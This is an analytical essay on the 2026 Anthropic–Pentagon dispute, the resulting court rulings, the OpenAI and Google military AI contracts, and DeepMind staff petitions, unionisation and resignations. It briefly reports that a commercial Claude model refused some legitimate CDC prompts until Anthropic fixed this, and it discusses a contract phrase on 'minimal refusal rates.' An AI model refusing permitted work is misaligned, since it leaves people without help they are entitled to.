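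On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic received the formal designation on March 4. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing that "I think we are very close here."

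### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because Hegseth had used two different laws.

The older law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On August 27 Judge Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit that definition. She also found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. Hegseth's order to contractors went beyond what the law allowed. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings a buyer can't inspect.

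The newer law, passed in 2018, has a broader definition, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review designations under it. In April that court refused to suspend the designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

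Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the 2018 law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, and that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic could not change a model already in use, but it shaped each new one through training, and the Pentagon would need new ones. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate", in a list with words such as "sabotage", meant deceptive acts, and that Congress had not aimed the law at a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

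The two rulings are legally compatible because the definitions differ. They also agree on the most important point for contract restrictions, which is that the Pentagon does not have to accept a supplier's terms. Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free" to choose its AI supplier, and Katsas treated the exclusion as a response to Anthropic's refusal of a term the Pentagon considered essential. So even if Anthropic wins on every claim, the courts will lift the punishment but will not make the Pentagon buy Claude on Anthropic's terms.

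On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. In early December 2026 there was no public sign of a settlement. The designation under the 2018 law remained in force, but Judge Lin had set aside the one under the older law.

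### "We Will Not Be Divided"

As Hegseth's deadline approached, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight (quoted in Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*).

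The letter had more than 200 signatures on February 27, Axios reported. A day later, 573 people at Google and 93 at OpenAI had signed, according to Mr Branding's blog post *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). Fortune put the total at nearly 900 by March 10. More than 100 Google AI employees wrote separately to Jeff Dean, asking Google to adopt Anthropic's two limits, according to The Decoder.

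The letter accused the Pentagon of exploiting each company's fear that the other would give in. Suppose Google and OpenAI would both rather keep the limits. If both refuse, the Pentagon has fewer good models to choose from and may have to compromise. If one gives in, the other loses the business and its refusal protects nobody. Each company therefore has a reason to give in as soon as it expects the other to. The letter's signers thought they could break this pattern by making their position public. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand", they wrote (quoted in Reece 2026).

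The scientists who boycotted missile-defense money had a similar problem, but they needed thousands of people to refuse, while here a handful of companies might have been enough. The letter could solve only part of the problem, because sharing information helps when every company wants to refuse but doubts the others will. If one company wants to be the only supplier, learning that its rivals will refuse makes signing more attractive. The letter's signers could also speak only for themselves. Executives sign the contracts, and OpenAI's executives reached a deal with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline. The letter also didn't cover Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which accepted the Pentagon's wording too.

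Some employees of both companies, speaking for themselves and not their employers, later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Fortune called it an unusual show of solidarity between rivals. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse shows that they filed in the D.C. Circuit on March 13 and again on April 22. Former military leaders, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and technology trade associations also filed briefs supporting Anthropic. The docket lists only one outside brief supporting the government, but two of the three judges ruled in the government's favor.

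### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI said it had obtained limits like the ones the Pentagon refused to give Anthropic. On February 28 it published the main clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. But the contract also allowed use for "all lawful purposes", and the published limits mostly matched existing law.

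The weapons clause, for instance, barred the military from letting the AI independently control autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Where no rule requires human control, the clause does not apply, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limit by changing its policy. The published text only partly supports this, because it gives a date for one Pentagon directive on autonomous systems, which requires testing, but not for the rules on human control. The parts of the contract that OpenAI did not publish may settle the question.

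The original surveillance clause forbade "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, again consistent with a list of laws. This did not address Amodei's worry about legal surveillance. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, argued in their brief in Anthropic's case that existing law does not adequately protect people when the government can run AI over the enormous amounts of data it already collects. Agencies can also buy some personal information, such as phone location records, that they might need a warrant to demand.

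Customers reacted quickly, and Claude's app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store, The Decoder reported. OpenAI employees were among those signing the open letter. On March 2 OpenAI announced an amendment stating that the system "shall not be intentionally used" to spy on Americans at home. The Pentagon understood this to prohibit deliberate tracking with commercially purchased data. It also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the services without a new agreement.

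OpenAI said it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible. But two days earlier it had called the original terms stronger than any previous agreement's, so the protest probably contributed to the change. The amendment improved the terms, especially on purchased data, but still had gaps. The new sentence begins by saying the limit is consistent with applicable laws, which might let the government argue that any lawful surveillance complies. The word "intentionally" also leaves room for information about Americans that the military collects while looking for something else. OpenAI announced no change to the weapons clause.

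Caitlin Kalinowski, who handled hardware and operations in OpenAI's robotics division, resigned on March 7, after the amendment. She accepted that AI had an important role in national security, but objected that OpenAI had moved too fast on two questions, spying on Americans without a judge's oversight and weapons that kill without a human's approval. These "deserved more deliberation than they got", she wrote, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Robotics head resigns after deal with Pentagon* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had himself called the deal "definitely rushed". The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026) notes that OpenAI disputed press descriptions of Kalinowski as the head of robotics.

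OpenAI relied less than Anthropic on contract wording and more on technical control. Its models would run only in the cloud, behind safety software that OpenAI operates and can update, and OpenAI staff with security clearances would be involved. If this works as OpenAI described it, the company can see and block far more than Anthropic could. OpenAI also argued that a cloud model can't power a fully autonomous weapon, which would need the model on board. That is a fair point about a drone that loses its connection, but a cloud model could still choose a weapon's targets before launch.

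OpenAI added that it could terminate the agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms, "as with any contract". That right is unusual for a Pentagon supplier, though prototype agreements can include it.

Under the reasoning of the September ruling, the controls that let a supplier enforce a restriction could also make it look like a risk. Katsas upheld the designation of Anthropic because the company might shape its model so that it would not perform functions the Pentagon wanted. A supplier that runs its own safety software has even more power to do this. The Pentagon agreed to OpenAI's arrangement and has shown no sign of turning against the company, but if the software ever blocked something the military considered important, Katsas's reasoning could apply to OpenAI too.

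### What the released contracts add

In September 2026, The Intercept published its findings from more than 400 pages of contract documents, which it had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The documents covered the 2025 prototype agreements of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and some later amendments.

The documents show a closer partnership than the public announcements suggested. All four companies agreed to brief the Pentagon on their models and give feedback on its AI strategy, and the Pentagon could brief them on military missions and threats. OpenAI's February 27 amendment provides for company engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. The government redacted the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI has the powers it described.

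The Google and xAI documents contain no such section. The Intercept was still waiting for both companies' contracts for classified networks, so the omission doesn't show that they lack oversight.

All four agreements mentioned refining models for areas such as "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that this cast doubt on the companies' supposed red lines. The wording is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an autonomous system may be a supply vehicle or a program that sorts documents, and Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare was in force when the company signed. Still, it suggests the companies were willing to work fairly close to their limits.

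One OpenAI document described models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI said the document was a draft and that the company had rejected the phrase. The Pentagon said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. The matching section of the February 27 contract is fully redacted, so outsiders cannot compare it with the document.

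A customer can want a low refusal rate for innocent reasons. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. A military would have the same trouble with a model that would not discuss weapons. The phrase "low refusal rate" is worrying mainly for a company that relies on refusals to enforce its red lines, as OpenAI partly does.

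### Google's agreement

Google signed its April agreement on classified networks despite a protest letter from nearly 600 employees and a campaign inside DeepMind. Google did not publish the contract, but The Information reported some of its clauses. Reuters summarized that report in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, but could not verify it. The comparison below uses OpenAI's published wording and the wording reported for Google.

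| | OpenAI, as amended March 2 | Google, as reported in April |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Surveillance | "Shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | "Should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | "Will not be used" to direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" them, including target selection, without appropriate human oversight and control |
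| Safety filters | OpenAI keeps full discretion | Google helps adjust them at the government's request |
| Seeing the use | OpenAI runs monitoring software and has cleared staff involved | No monitoring by Google reported |
| Refusing or leaving | OpenAI may terminate if the Pentagon breaks the terms | No right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions; exit terms not public |

Google's weapons clause is broader than OpenAI's in that it mentions target selection and doesn't depend on whether another rule already requires human control. It might be the stronger of the two if it began with "shall not".

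But the reported clause says only that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" these purposes. Alex Turner, the DeepMind researcher who later resigned, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" (quoted in Axios, *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). Jacob Krell, a director at a security firm, told ClearanceJobs that the guardrails were "public relations language, not operational controls".

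Neither man is a lawyer, but their reading fits normal contract drafting. "Shall", "must" and "will not" create duties, while "should" usually makes a recommendation. "Not intended for" describes the parties' intent and doesn't require either of them to do anything. Google would therefore find it hard to prove a breach if the military used Gemini for mass surveillance. It could argue that the clause's opening words, "the parties agree", must have been meant to have some effect, and a judge might accept that. Google would still have to learn about the use first, and then overcome the sentence denying it any veto over lawful decisions.

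The exception, "without appropriate human oversight and control", comes at the end of the clause, so it may apply to surveillance as well as weapons. If it does, the clause would not even discourage mass surveillance as long as somebody was supervising it. The reported text does not define "appropriate".

Google said it remained committed to the consensus that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. This commitment is a published principle, much like the one Google removed in 2025, and the contract as reported does little to make it binding.

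### Replacing Anthropic

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with a group of technology companies to put AI on its classified networks, and left Anthropic out. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, counted seven companies. JBizNews' *Pentagon Awards Classified AI Contracts to Eight Tech Firms* (2026) listed eight: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Reflection AI and Oracle. Nvidia is best known for chips, and Amazon and Oracle for cloud computing, but OpenAI and Google alone gave the Pentagon two substitutes for Claude.

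The change took months. In March, after Hegseth's ban, the US command running the war with Iran was still using Claude to help identify targets, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, as of September, the Pentagon expected to finish moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October. Anthropic kept its own limits by refusing, but the Pentagon still got AI under looser terms.

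Anthropic kept some ties with the wider government. In April, while fighting the designation in court, it briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity capabilities, and gave some agencies access to it. According to news reports that Judge Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using the model.

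## Bargaining power inside an AI lab

Employees of an AI lab can hurt their employer in four main ways. They can take scarce skills to a competitor. They can stop working, or stop doing the work the company most needs. They can tell outsiders what they know. They may also have rights that a court or public body will enforce, such as a right to make the company negotiate with their union. Each of these gives employees bargaining power only if managers believe employees will use it.

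Staff at Google DeepMind have tried all four since 2024, and they have disagreed about what works. Alex Turner, a research scientist there until June 2026, thought that a few people whom Google couldn't replace would have more influence than hundreds of signatures. Other employees organized letters and then a union because they thought Google could ignore any one of them but not all of them together. By early December 2026, neither approach had ended a military contract, although staff had won more freedom to criticize the company.

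### Turner's campaign

In January 2026, after officers of the Department of Homeland Security shot and killed two people, Turner set out to get Google to stop selling cloud services to the agencies responsible. Google had already ignored a large petition, and he judged that sit-ins, strikes and even the loss of 100 ordinary research engineers would not change its position either. He reasoned that AI teams depend on a few star researchers, so he might need only ten of them, or one. He chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of its Gemini project, who had publicly criticized the immigration agency.

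He had another reason to keep the group small. If several senior people threaten to leave together, management can offer some of them large bonuses to stay, and the rest can no longer be sure that anyone will go with them.

Turner turned his attention to military AI in February, when the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum. On February 26 he urged colleagues in a DeepMind discussion channel to stand with Anthropic. More than 125 people reacted with a heart, and he approached them privately about a petition asking Dean to oppose a similar deal at Google. Turner counts about 250 signatures, while the press reported more than 100. Reporters may have seen an earlier count, but only Turner gives the higher number. The petition asked for protection from surveillance only for Americans, to match Anthropic's limits, and Turner later regretted opening with such a small request.

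In March, Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, as Turner had encouraged him to do. The New York Times reported on March 18 that Google employees' signatures on the brief had added to some officials' fear that Google would agree to a deal and then back out, as it had over Maven. This is the best outside evidence for Turner's theory, because a small number of well-known researchers seem to have made the Pentagon hesitate. But Google and the Pentagon had an agreement within six weeks.

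Turner got less help from outside Google. At a conference in Paris, he asked Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned for years against autonomous weapons, to make a public statement. By Turner's account, Russell said he would if he had time, and his organization promised to poll its members, but neither the statement nor the poll appeared.

### The framework

Turner and Dean had lunch on March 17. Turner thought that if Dean confronted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, without a specific request, Pichai could satisfy him with vague promises. So Turner brought a 25-page framework, which he had written on his vacation days and later published in a generic form.

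The proposed contract terms would have banned indiscriminate profiling of people and choosing targets without human control, but allowed uses such as missile defense. The chief scientist would have appointed a seven-member review body to advise on contracts, with two seats going to Google Cloud, the division that wanted the sales. Members would have recused themselves from reviewing their own deals, and the body could have delayed a contract by at most ten days.

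Google's leaders could still have overruled the review body, but a yearly report to all of the company's AI staff would have disclosed every override. To dissolve the body, they would have had to give notice and disclose any unresolved findings of non-compliance. Turner designed these rules so that Google could not drop the framework as quietly as it had dropped its 2018 promise on weapons. He also included a few provisions he expected to give up in negotiation, such as a right to appeal to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

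This would have improved on Google's published principles, mainly because staff would have learned about exceptions. But it depended entirely on the chief scientist. Turner had Dean in mind, and Dean left the company less than five months later. A successor who cared less about the subject could have filled the seats with people who approved everything.

Turner suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner has declined to describe the rest of the lunch. On April 1 he sent the framework directly to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner wrote that they did not answer his first message, then one of them referred him to more junior colleagues, who liked the framework but said a response would take months. He offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions and heard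 nothing back. He added that senior managers had assured him throughout March that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal.

Google signed the deal in late April. Turner found out from a group chat at 11:45 one night, and wrote that Google never announced it internally. He left on June 9.

Other evidence confirms that the petition existed, that Dean signed the brief and that Google made the agreement. Turner's account is the only source for the lunch, Hassabis's instruction, the managers' assurances and the support that several senior colleagues had supposedly promised if Dean acted. It is detailed and often unflattering to him, but he was also explaining why he quit, and the people he criticizes might remember the events differently.

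Turner's guess about what Dean did is weaker. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, a shorter version of the essay, he inferred that Dean had never threatened to resign, because a threat should have produced at least some binding terms. But the Pentagon was demanding "any lawful use" from every AI supplier, and Turner concedes that it would have refused his terms. A successful threat would most likely have led to no agreement, and a failed one might have left the agreement just as it is. OpenAI got somewhat firmer wording, so Google could probably have asked for more, but that is little evidence of what Dean said in private.

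Nobody has really tested whether one irreplaceable person could have stopped the deal, and that is a problem for the theory. The people Google most needs to keep tend to be senior and close to its leaders, and have often put decades of work into the company. They may be the least likely to threaten to leave, and a campaign that depends on one of them has no fallback if that person refuses. Turner seems to have reached a similar view. He concluded that society can't rely on ethically motivated people to stand firm, and called for binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually laws.

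### The letters

In the spring of 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organizations, as TIME reported that August. Google kept the contracts.

The letter of April 2026 was larger, with more than 600 signatures from across Google. The signers asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. Turner signed although he thought that was the wrong limit to set. Stanford's academic senate had set almost the same limit in 1969 to protect open research, but Google's employees worried that nobody at the company would be able to see what the military did with Gemini.

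The letter came too late to have much chance. It became public on April 27, and news of the signed agreement came out within a day. Also, well under 1% of Google's staff signed it, compared with about 5% for the Maven letter, and managers can't tell from a signature alone whether the signer would quit or stop working.

### The union drive

DeepMind staff in London began trying to unionize in February 2025, when Google dropped its promise not to build weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarizes WIRED's reporting. In early May 2026, a week after the Pentagon deal, they asked Google to recognize two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite.

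Newspapers reported that DeepMind workers had voted to unionize, with 98% in favor, but only CWU members had voted. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, noted that there had been no general staff vote. People who have already joined a union are likely to want it recognized, so the 98% is weak evidence of what other employees wanted.

The organizers made four main demands:

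- The US and Israeli militaries should stop using Google's AI.
- Google should restore its promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.
- An independent body should oversee the company's ethics.
- Each employee should have the right to refuse, on moral grounds, to contribute to a project.

One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff influence had always come from "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough". The union's supporters agreed with Turner on this but disagreed with him about who could do it.

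They gave Google ten working days to respond. On May 20 it declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but offered to meet them through Acas, Britain's public mediation service, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, later complained that management had left the talks to human resources and labor relations staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and had listened to staff who wanted a union and staff who didn't.

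On November 12 the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the body that can order a ballot. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an article sympathetic to the organizers, reported on December 1 that the vote would happen soon but gave no date. The organizers hoped that more than half the office would take part.

The committee may first have to decide who can vote. Steinhorn said the union would represent 1,200 employees, while WIRED reported roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles. The difference could affect the result if, for example, staff working on Gemini feel differently from those in other jobs. The same CWU branch is also seeking recognition for the Wikimedia Foundation's UK staff, but the two sides could not agree on how to treat managers. The committee scheduled a hearing for October 29 and expected to rule by November 20, according to Wiki Workers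 United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026). A similar disagreement at DeepMind could delay its ballot by weeks.

British law has also made it easier for unions to reach Google's staff. New rules that took effect at the end of October let unions communicate with workers who aren't members, according to Telecompaper's *Google signs worker access agreement with UK union Prospect*. Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026) reports that Google then agreed to let Prospect recruit at its UK offices, including King's Cross. Prospect is not part of the DeepMind application. Because access is now a legal right, Google can't end it the way it could close internal mailing lists after Maven.

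### What recognition would cover

If the unions win the ballot, Google will have to negotiate with them, but perhaps not about the military. Under the British procedure, a union that wins recognition against the employer's wishes can insist on bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, but other subjects require the employer's agreement. Google seems to have had this limit in mind from the start. In May it declined what it described as a request to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday", and according to Steinhorn it now argues that staff cannot negotiate over which contracts or technologies they work on.

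Google is probably right about what the law can force it to discuss. None of the four demands is about pay, hours or holidays. The right to refuse a project comes closest to an ordinary condition of employment, and Google could grant it most easily because it would lose no customers by doing so. The other three would change what Google sells or who supervises it.

Recognition could still help. Managers would have to meet staff representatives, who could, for example, offer to accept a smaller raise in return for a right to refuse military projects. Many DeepMind researchers are paid well enough that they might find this trade attractive. But Google could refuse it, because the law requires an employer to negotiate but not to concede. Recognition would also cover only UK staff, while DeepMind has about a dozen offices in North America and Europe.

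### Research strikes

In May, DeepMind staff in several countries were considering a research strike, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. They would abstain from work they expected to significantly improve core products such as Gemini. The strike would be partial, since they would presumably keep doing their other tasks.

Researchers could make good use of their scarce skills by refusing only the work that improves models. An ordinary strike at DeepMind might take a while to affect anyone, since a trained model keeps running when its researchers stay home. But Google is competing with several companies to release better models, and even a few weeks without progress could hurt it. Refusing only this work would also not cut off the many people who use Gemini for harmless purposes.

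A partial strike also has drawbacks. Research is unpredictable, so managers might not be able to tell a strike from an unproductive month unless the strikers announced what they were withholding. They could then lose pay or face discipline. British law protects strikers from dismissal only if their union has held a proper ballot and the dispute is mainly about matters such as their own pay, conditions or duties. A strike for the right to refuse military projects might qualify, but one to make Google drop the Israeli army as a customer probably would not.

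The staff have not publicly acted on the idea. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had been part of the union drive, told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes" because their systems need continuous maintenance, but added that she wasn't saying a strike was close.

### The resignations

Few people left at first. When Turner published his essay in the summer, he knew of only one other person who had quit over the Pentagon deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android software. Mayrhofer said management had "lost its moral compass", according to *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026), a report on his resignation in June.

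Two more DeepMind researchers resigned in October. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), which reproduces part of a BBC report, names them as Andreas Kirsch and Liguori. Kirsch objected that Google could not control how the Pentagon used its AI and could see little of that use. He doubted that the company's oversight was good enough for military work or for safely developing superintelligence later.

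Liguori had first spent about eight months trying to persuade her colleagues. Her team looked for beneficial uses of AI, and she worked on moving electricity through the grid more efficiently. When she returned from maternity leave in August 2025, she wrote to her team about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. A senior manager refused to let her raise it at a team meeting. She then posted news articles in internal channels. According to her account in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), posts containing the word "genocide" disappeared under a policy against aggressive language.

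The day after news of the Pentagon agreement, Liguori stopped working, using sick leave and vacation days, and she formally resigned on October 20. Biddle calls this a personal sick-out. It was in effect a one-person research strike, but it put no pressure on Google's military business because she researched power grids. Employees who improve Gemini are the ones whose absence the Pentagon might notice, but they may be less inclined to object.

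It is hard to judge how much Google fears losing its researchers. Steinhorn reports that they are difficult to replace, and that retaining them is a major concern for DeepMind's human resources staff. But one current employee told the BBC that plenty of people at the start of their careers could fill the vacancies, and called this a possible "changing of the guard". Both could be true, since Google could replace most of its engineers and still fear losing a few dozen. Some organizers want to secure a union soon, before companies can say that AI can do the researchers' jobs.

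Resignations also hurt the union drive. Only current employees' votes will count, so the union loses a likely yes vote each time an opponent of military work leaves.

### The lifelong ban on criticism

Liguori had more effect by speaking publicly than by withholding her work. Many DeepMind employees had signed contracts with a lifelong non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticize the company. She broke hers by speaking to the BBC and also made the contract's terms public. She argued that stating facts is not criticism. After looking into it, she concluded that no other leading AI lab had such a restrictive clause. OpenAI had made some departing employees sign lifelong non-disparagement terms, but released most of them in 2024 after a public outcry.

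Dozens of current staff joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), which summarizes a Washington Post report of November 3. It was unclear whether Google would sue anyone, or win if it did. British law protects workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, whatever their contracts say, but it would not necessarily protect someone whose only objection to a lawful military contract is moral. One employee pointed out that a clause can intimidate people even if no court would enforce it.

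Google conceded part of this within days. In the first week of November, an executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticized Google after leaving. Google also said it had already changed new employees' contracts, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Researchers wanted the old contracts changed too, and by December 1 Google was looking into doing so.

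The concession is useful, but until Google amends the old contracts, former employees are relying on a promise it could withdraw. The promise also covers only people who have left, so it does little for employees who want to criticize a military contract and keep their jobs.

This is the only staff demand that had produced a clear change by early December. The American and Israeli contracts continue, and Google has not restored its promise on weapons or given employees a right to refuse projects. It has arguably weakened oversight. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that Google is moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs division, raising fears that the team will lose access and independence.

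Google probably dropped the ban on criticism first because the clause was embarrassing and perhaps unenforceable, and because dropping it did not require giving up any revenue or asking the Pentagon's permission.

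## Whether employees should have a say in military contracts

Google's staff have had little influence over its military contracts, but whether they should have more is a separate question. Employees who object usually argue that they would share the blame for whatever the military does with their work. People who defend the contracts reply that another company would do the work anyway, or that elected governments should decide how a country defends itself. Employees who agree that a contract is wrong still disagree about whether to stay and argue or leave. University scientists could also appeal to academic freedom, but that argument is weak in a company, where managers assign the work.

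Giving employees a say can mean letting them refuse particular work or giving them some power over whether the company signs a contract. A good argument for the right to refuse doesn't always justify giving them that power.

### Complicity

The argument from complicity has three premises:

1. People who knowingly help someone else do wrong share responsibility for it.
2. The military will foreseeably do wrong with the product.
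3. The employee's work helps it to do so.

The signers of the Maven letter made a similar argument in 2018. Sofia Liguori, who resigned from DeepMind in October 2026, told Biddle that she could no longer stand working for a company that was going to help kill people. Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* cites a Guardian report in which another DeepMind worker said that many colleagues had struggled with what they saw as complicity in Israel's war in Gaza.

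An obvious objection to the first premise is that nearly everyone helps an army somehow, as taxpayers do by funding it and farmers by feeding it. The usual reply is that responsibility comes in degrees, depending on how much people contribute and how much they know. A locksmith is hardly to blame if one student in his evening class turns to burglary, but he is to blame if he keeps giving lessons to a man he knows to be a burglar.

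The second premise requires a judgment about the particular customer. Most people are not pacifists. In *Technology and the US military* (2018), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, reminded his staff that American soldiers had helped end slavery and liberate Western Europe. If engineers share the blame for an unjust airstrike, they should also share the credit for an air defense system that saves a city. Liguori made such a judgment when she objected to Google's contracts with the United States and Israel. An "any lawful use" agreement makes the judgment harder because it covers good and bad uses together, so engineers can't support only the uses they approve of.

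The third premise is the difficult one for AI labs. Google's engineers improve Gemini for all its users, and they can't see what the military does with it on classified networks. That doesn't by itself rule out complicity, because people can foresee a kind of use without seeing any instance of it. Workers in a shell factory don't know where each shell will land, but they know the army will fire the shells. The US military was already using Claude to help find targets in Iran before Google signed its agreement, so Google could foresee that the military might use Gemini the same way, though not which strikes would be wrongful or how many.

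It would be unfair to blame a Gemini engineer for a particular bombing she could not have known about or stopped. A fairer criticism is that Google supplies the model on terms that give it little chance of finding out about misuse and no veto over lawful operations. Most of the responsibility for that belongs to the executives who negotiated the terms.

Liguori researched power grids and probably contributed nothing to the military's use of Gemini. Part of her complaint was about the technology itself and would apply even if Google had no military customers. She wrote in her resignation letter that racing to deploy AI agents in today's society would "definitely be a net evil", which is an argument against building such systems at all. Calling her complicit in a war assumes that working for a company supports everything it does, and that assumption would make the company's cooks complicit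 too.

The argument from complicity most clearly supports a right to refuse. Smith offered something close to this in 2018, when he told employees who objected to a project that Microsoft would help them move to another one. This can work when the military project is separate, but no part of Gemini is specifically military, so an engineer has no military project to leave. Nearly every improvement to the model could reach the Pentagon as well as other users. An engineer can avoid contributing only if they stop working on the model or the contract changes. People who build general-purpose models therefore have a stronger claim to a say in the contract's terms than people whose employer makes missiles in a separate division.

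### "Someone else will do it"

Defenders of a contract often say that if their company refuses, a less scrupulous one will take the work. This is a claim about consequences. They usually conclude from it that their company does nothing wrong by accepting, but that is a claim about responsibility and needs a separate argument.

Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, made part of the case about consequences in his 2025 interview with Perrigo. He said that openly available models were "pretty good", and that once a model is open "the whole world can use it for anything". For custom work, he said, Google would concentrate on areas where it was best in the world, such as cyber defense and biosecurity, and he thought it had a "moral duty" to help there. These positions are consistent, because Google adds little harm where others could easily replace it and can do the most good where it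 is hard to replace. But this also implies that Google's refusal would matter most where its technology is better than anyone else's. The Pentagon could have downloaded a free model but also wanted Gemini, presumably because it expected Gemini to be better for some purposes.

To settle the claim about consequences, one would need to know how long the military went without the technology after a refusal, how well the replacement worked, what limits the new supplier obtained, and whether the refusal made other suppliers more willing to ask for limits.

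Much of this is secret, but some of it is public. Palantir took over Maven, and OpenAI and Google were ready to replace Anthropic, though moving classified work off Claude took months. The new suppliers accepted looser terms than Anthropic had wanted, which supports the prediction that someone worse will step in. But OpenAI also sought limits, and it might have asked for fewer if Anthropic had not refused first.

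Lovely is more hopeful. He replies that workers at the competing companies have leverage too, and that there is "immense power in examples and precedents". So far the precedents have been weak. Microsoft and Amazon employees protested after Google's staff did in 2018, and mostly lost. Alex Turner, who resigned from DeepMind over the Pentagon deal, accepts that Elon Musk's xAI would have supplied the military whatever Google did. But he thinks, though nobody can test it now, that if Google had shown some independence earlier, it might have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic.

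Even perfect evidence about consequences would not settle who is responsible. In 1973 the English philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George, who opposes chemical and biological weapons but badly needs a job. A laboratory that researches these weapons offers him one. If he declines, the job will go to a chemist who has no such scruples and will pursue the research more zealously. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their results, would probably tell George to accept. Williams thought this answer ignored the special responsibility each of us has for what we do, rather than for what other people do.

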